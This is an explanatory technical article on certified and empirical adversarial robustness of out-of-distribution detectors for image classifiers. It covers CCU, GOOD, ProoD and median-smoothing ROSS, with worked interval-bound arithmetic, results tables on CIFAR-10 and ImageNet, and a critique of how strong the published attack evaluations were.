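
Proofs can guarantee a limit on how far an attacker can raise the confidence of an OOD image. They don't yet cover attacks on ID images, and on CIFAR-10 the guaranteed AUROC is close to chance. Averaging over noise raises AUROC under attack from almost zero to about 50%, but an attacker could probably do more damage than the published tests show.

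### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is an upper bound, computed from the network's weights, on the maximum confidence in the ball B(x, ε) around an outlier x. An attack gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives the example of a chimpanzee photograph, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes. The paper's network keeps its confidence on the photograph below 22.7% under every perturbation of up to 0.01 per colour value, or about 2.5 grey levels. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

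An evaluator computes a guaranteed AUROC by replacing each outlier's score with its certified maximum and leaving the ID images clean. The true AUROC under the worst outlier attack lies between this guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC measured under an actual attack. A guaranteed AUROC of 42% means that in at least 42% of pairs of one ID image and one outlier, the ID image scores higher, whatever the attacker does to the outlier.

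### Interval bounds through one small layer

The usual way to compute such a bound is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take.

Take an image with only two values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. The network has one layer with two units, and g is the lead of class A's logit over class B's:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

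g = h₁ − h₂

A unit's value is highest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight is at its lower limit, so the highest h₁ is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. A unit's value is lowest when these limits are swapped.

| Quantity | Clean value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
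| g | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

With two classes, a lead of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.71, so no permitted perturbation can raise the confidence from its clean value of 0.62 to above 0.71.

The bound is slightly too high because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and no single image produces both. h₁ is highest only when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, where h₂ is 0.1, not 0. The real maximum of g is 0.8, which gives a confidence of 0.69.

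This slack accumulates from layer to layer. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Bitterwolf and colleagues got an average certified upper bound on confidence of 100.0% on every outlier set, which is uninformative. The bounds become useful only when training keeps them small.

### CCU: density models around the classifier

Matthias Hein's group at the University of Tübingen developed three certified detectors. The earliest is Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), from Meinke and Hein's *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019). It fits two density models to the images, one for ID images and one for outliers, each a mixture of 100 bell-shaped clusters. If the ID density at an image is r times the outlier density, the final probability of class y is

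(r · p(y) + 1/k) / (r + 1)

where p(y) is the softmax probability. When r is small, the output is almost uniform however confident the softmax is. With ten classes, an r of at most 0.011 keeps the confidence at or below 11%. To cover a whole ball, CCU computes r as if the image had moved as close as possible to every ID cluster and as far as possible from every outlier cluster.

Meinke and Hein tested this on 200 images of uniform noise. Around each image, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence is guaranteed to be at most 1.1 times that of a uniform prediction, then ran PGD inside that ball with 500 steps and 50 restarts. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.0% for both OE and ODIN and 100.0% for CCU. CCU's classification error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network.

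However, noise is the easiest kind of outlier, and the ball doesn't match the usual attacker. The ball's radius varies from image to image, and its distance measure gives extra weight to directions in which real images vary little. Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated the radius needed to contain every perturbation of up to 0.01 per value. In 3,072 dimensions, those perturbations can have a Euclidean length of 0.55, and the weighting makes them longer still. At the required radius, CCU's bound on noise images was higher than its confidence on any ID test image, so its guaranteed AUROC against a per-pixel attacker is zero.

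### GOOD: training on the bound itself

Bitterwolf and colleagues' own detector, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), replaces OE's loss on outliers with one computed from interval bounds. For each outlier, let a be the highest certified difference between any two logits in the ball. Training minimises

log(a²/2 + 1)

which is zero only when all the logits tie throughout the ball. The logarithm matters early in training, when a can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss.

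On CIFAR-10, applying this loss to every outlier worked poorly because the training outliers still included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. The network could guarantee low confidence on those only by also lowering its confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. A version called GOOD₈₀ therefore applies the certified loss only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest bounds in each batch, and applies the same loss without perturbation to the rest.

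GOOD works very well when the ID images look unlike other images. Trained on house numbers, GOOD₁₀₀ had a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 images with a budget of 0.03, or nearly eight grey levels. OE reached only 60.2% under an actual attack. GOOD₁₀₀ also labelled 96.3% of house numbers correctly, slightly more than an ordinary network of the same design. Its guarantee against smooth noise was lower, at 73.5%.

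### ProoD: a certified gatekeeper

GOOD needs shallow networks, because interval bounds become too loose in deep ones. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 90% matches an ordinary network of that shallow design, but a ResNet-18 reaches 95%. ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein introduced in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021), avoids this cost by splitting the job between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability q that the image is ID, and an ordinary deep classifier supplies the class probabilities p(y). The output is

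q · p(y) + (1 − q)/k

Since p(y) is at most 1, the confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/k. If interval bounds show that q stays below 0.2 throughout the ball, the confidence with ten classes stays below 0.28, even if the attacker makes the classifier certain. Only the five-layer discriminator needs a certificate, so the classifier can have any design.

The classifier and discriminator compensate for each other's errors. A discriminator mistake on a clean outlier does little harm because the classifier, trained with OE, gives nearly uniform probabilities. The classifier may fail on attacked outliers, but the discriminator limits the damage.

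Ordinary ReLU networks become overconfident on inputs far from the training data. To counter this, the discriminator's last layer is also constrained to have only negative weights. The ReLU values feeding into it can't be negative, and as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, some of them grow without limit, which drives q towards zero.

This table compares the detectors on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as outliers. The attacker perturbs only the outliers, with a budget of 0.01, and all the networks learned from 80 Million Tiny Images. Values are in per cent:

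| Detector | Label accuracy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE, shallow network | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| CCU, shallow network | 91.6 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| OE, ResNet-18 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| ProoD | 95.5 | 96.0 | 43.9 | 41.9 |

ProoD gets its guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy or clean detection. But the guaranteed AUROC is below chance, and so is the AUROC under an actual attack. The guarantee is a little higher for easier outliers, at 48.8% for house numbers. When Meinke and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with a different set of training outliers, guarantees ranged from 9.0% to 22.5% in their main tests.

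ProoD did better on larger photographs. For a classifier of nine animal groups from ImageNet, the guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft. With perturbations of up to 8/255, three times the limit used in training, the guarantees fell only to 42.8% and 57.0%.

### Why the proof is still worth having

The AUROC measured under attack depends on the attack used. For GOOD₈₀, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 48.2%, while Meinke and colleagues later measured 63.9% on the same published network with the same budget. The earlier test also reused perturbations that had worked on other networks, a step that the later list of attacks doesn't include. The guaranteed AUROC was almost the same in both tests, at 42.3% and 42.5%.

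Outlier attacks are prone to this problem because OE-style training produces flat outputs. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several versions of PGD with a gradient-free search. They also started PGD from seven different points per image, including a reduced-contrast copy of the image.

That combination broke earlier defences. ATOM's reported AUROCs were nearly perfect at a perturbation size of 8/255, but Meinke and colleagues reduced the published CIFAR-10 network's AUROC to 14.4% against CIFAR-100 images at a size of only 0.01. ACET, which adversarially trains on outliers, kept an AUROC of 80.5% when trained on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2% when trained on CIFAR-100.

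In ProoD's main tests, the results under attack and the guaranteed results differ by at most 1.4 points, so neither a stronger attack nor a tighter proof could change them much.

### A guarantee on AUROC doesn't secure a threshold

ProoD gives almost no protection against attacks when its threshold is set to accept 95% of clean ID images. In Meinke and colleagues' main test, the detector accepted 48.0% of clean CIFAR-100 outliers at that threshold and 99.7% of attacked ones. For images of house numbers, the attack raised the rate from 9.1% to 100.0%.

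Part of the reason is that Meinke and colleagues protect clean performance by adding a constant to the discriminator's logit after training, usually 3 on CIFAR-10. With a constant of 3, an outlier whose certified maximum logit was −1 has a maximum of 2, which raises the limit on q from 0.27 to 0.88 and the limit on the confidence to 0.89. Many ID images have higher confidence than that, so AUROC stays well above zero, but the limit is above the confidence of the least confident 5% of ID images, which set the threshold.

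The discriminator on its own has a better guarantee here but is a poor detector. It accepts 83.9% of clean CIFAR-100 outliers and is guaranteed to accept at most 87.5% of attacked ones.

### ID images remain uncovered

None of these three certificates applies to an attacked ID image. Meinke and colleagues left ID images out on purpose. They say that some small perturbations make an ID image so untypical that a detector should arguably reject it, and that robustness around ID images reduces accuracy. The omission leaves half of the error unbounded under Chen and colleagues' definition of robust OOD detection. ProoD's classifier is trained with ordinary OE, so an inlier attack would probably work about as well on ProoD as on OE.

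Interval bounds could also cover ID images, since they give a lowest value as well as a highest one, but training with them lowers accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a classifier trained with interval bounds to keep its labels under attacks of 2/255, which reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Meinke and colleagues also tried combining their discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier. The combination had an accuracy of 87.35% and an AUROC of 75.6% when CIFAR-100 outliers were attacked at 0.01, but the classifier alone already reached an AUROC of 75.3%. The guaranteed AUROC was only 14.3%, perhaps because adversarial training lowers confidence on ID images, leaving fewer of them above the certified limit. They didn't attack the ID images in this test either.

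### Newer certificates answer different questions

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection for any network design without extra training, and also certifies robustness on ID images. The certificates cover perturbations up to a given Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 values by one grey level produces a perturbation of length 0.22, and changing them by eight levels produces one of length 1.74. A certificate must extend at least that far to cover the attacks discussed here.

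*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) measures the distance between an image's features and those of the nearest training image, and uses extreme value statistics to decide when that distance is suspicious. It guarantees the detection of adversarial examples only if the perturbation exceeds a minimum size. This guarantee suits a system meant to catch altered images, but not OOD detection, where an attacker prefers small perturbations and rejecting a slightly altered ID image counts as an error.

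### ROSS: a median over noisy copies

Smoothing replaces an image's score with a summary of the scores of many noisy copies. *Detection as Regression* (2020), a paper on certified object detection, recommends the median because a few extreme values can distort the mean.

The median also comes with a certificate. If the perturbation has length r and the noise has standard deviation σ, the median after the attack must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the clean scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When r equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

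ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026, applies median smoothing to an existing score such as MSP, without retraining the network. It works in four steps:

1. Make 25 copies of the image with random Gaussian noise, and compute the base score of each.
2. Take the median, M.
3. Take the median absolute deviation, D, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from M.
4. Compare M with a threshold S₉₅ that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. If M is lower, the final score is M. If it is higher, the final score is S₉₅ + (M − S₉₅)(1 + λ/D), with λ = 0.05.

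The last step raises high scores more when they are stable. Suppose S₉₅ is 0.80 and two images both have a median of 0.90. The image with D = 0.01 gets a final score of 0.80 + 0.10 × 6 = 1.40, while the one with D = 0.10 gets 0.80 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.95. An image with a median of 0.60 keeps that score however stable it is, because some outliers have low but very stable scores.

The reward assumes that OOD scores vary more than ID scores. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that small perturbations lower OOD scores more easily than ID scores, but also that ID scores become less stable as the number of classes grows.

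Stoica and colleagues' results show the same limit. With GEN as the base score, the reward raised clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 83.73% to 84.72%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it changed AUROC by less than 0.1 points. They report results for the median without the reward only on clean images, so it isn't clear how much the median and the reward each contribute under attack.

The reward also can't change any decision at the threshold S₉₅, since a final score exceeds S₉₅ exactly when the median does. It only reorders images above that point. If Stoica and colleagues' FPR95 were the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, the reward should hardly affect it. They report a drop from 53.79% to 45.77%, so they very probably treat OOD as the positive class and count rejected ID images.

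### What the noise costs

Here are the AUROCs of ROSS with MSP as the base score, in per cent, when the attacker perturbs either the ID images or the outliers:

| Training data | Attacked images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ID | 77.65 | 69.71 | 52.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD | 77.65 | 69.98 | 52.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID | 60.73 | 52.73 | 38.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | OOD | 61.12 | 52.84 | 37.54 |

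ROSS's AUROC is almost the same whether the inliers or the outliers are attacked, unlike that of plain MSP, which falls below 4% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 when the outliers are attacked. But an AUROC of 52% isn't useful detection, since random scores would give 50%. Attacking inliers and outliers at once would probably push ROSS below that.

The amount of noise sets the balance between clean and attacked performance. With GEN as the base score on CIFAR-10, AUROC was:

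| Noise σ | Clean | ID attacked, 8/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 44.82 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 54.90 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 56.85 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 55.80 | 50.46 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 and describe the loss in clean performance as minimal, though it is more than six points compared with the lowest noise level. At 0.25, attacks barely lower the AUROC because the detector already performs poorly without them. The method adds little computing time because a graphics card can process the noisy copies together. Time per image rose from 9.6 to about 11.4 milliseconds.

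ROSS has no useful certificate at these budgets. With σ = 0.1, a perturbation of one grey level per value has r/σ = 2.2, so the certificate only places the attacked median between roughly the 1st and 99th percentiles. At eight grey levels, r/σ is 17, and the interval includes practically every possible score. Narrowing that interval to the 16th and 84th percentiles would take noise with σ = 1.74, which is more than the range from black to white.

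### Was the attack on ROSS strong enough?

ROSS has no certificate, so the evidence that it is robust depends on the attack used to test it. The main attack runs PGD on the base score of the image without noise, then passes the resulting image to ROSS, so it doesn't target ROSS itself.

The attack follows gradients at a point well away from all the noisy copies that ROSS scores, so those gradients may be a poor guide to the scores ROSS uses. With σ = 0.1, a noisy copy typically lies about 5.5 from the image in Euclidean distance, while a perturbation of 8/255 moves the image by at most 1.74.

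Stoica and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over random noise. They used five noise samples and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the main attack, leaving AUROC about three points higher. They give several reasons for regarding their evaluation as sufficient:

- The base score gives the most precise gradient, and shifting the base scores far enough also shifts their median.
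- Gao and colleagues (2022), whom they cite, found that averaging over noise gains nothing over ordinary PGD unless σ is at least 0.5.
- Averaged gradients vary a lot from sample to sample.
- Smoothing describes the score's behaviour around the image and doesn't hide gradients.
- Black-box attacks couldn't reliably lower ROSS's performance at budgets up to 8/255.

Varying gradients are a reason to average over more samples. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using 500 samples instead of five would cut the error to a tenth. When an attack that accounts for the defence does worse than one that ignores it, the most likely explanation is that its search worked poorly. The black-box result adds little, because ordinary PGD had already weakened the detector considerably at the same budgets.

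A stronger test would average gradients over hundreds of fresh noise samples at every step, and increase the samples and steps until AUROC stopped falling. It would attack both ID images and outliers, at 8/255 as well as 4/255. It would also start some runs from the perturbations that ordinary PGD finds, and keep the worst result for each image, so the combined attack could not be weaker than the main one.

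For outliers, the attacker should also target the stability reward. An outlier that gets high confidence on nearly every noisy copy has a high median and a small deviation, so ROSS would raise its score further. PGD on the base score doesn't optimize for high confidence across noisy copies, so the published figures don't measure how easily an attacker could achieve it.
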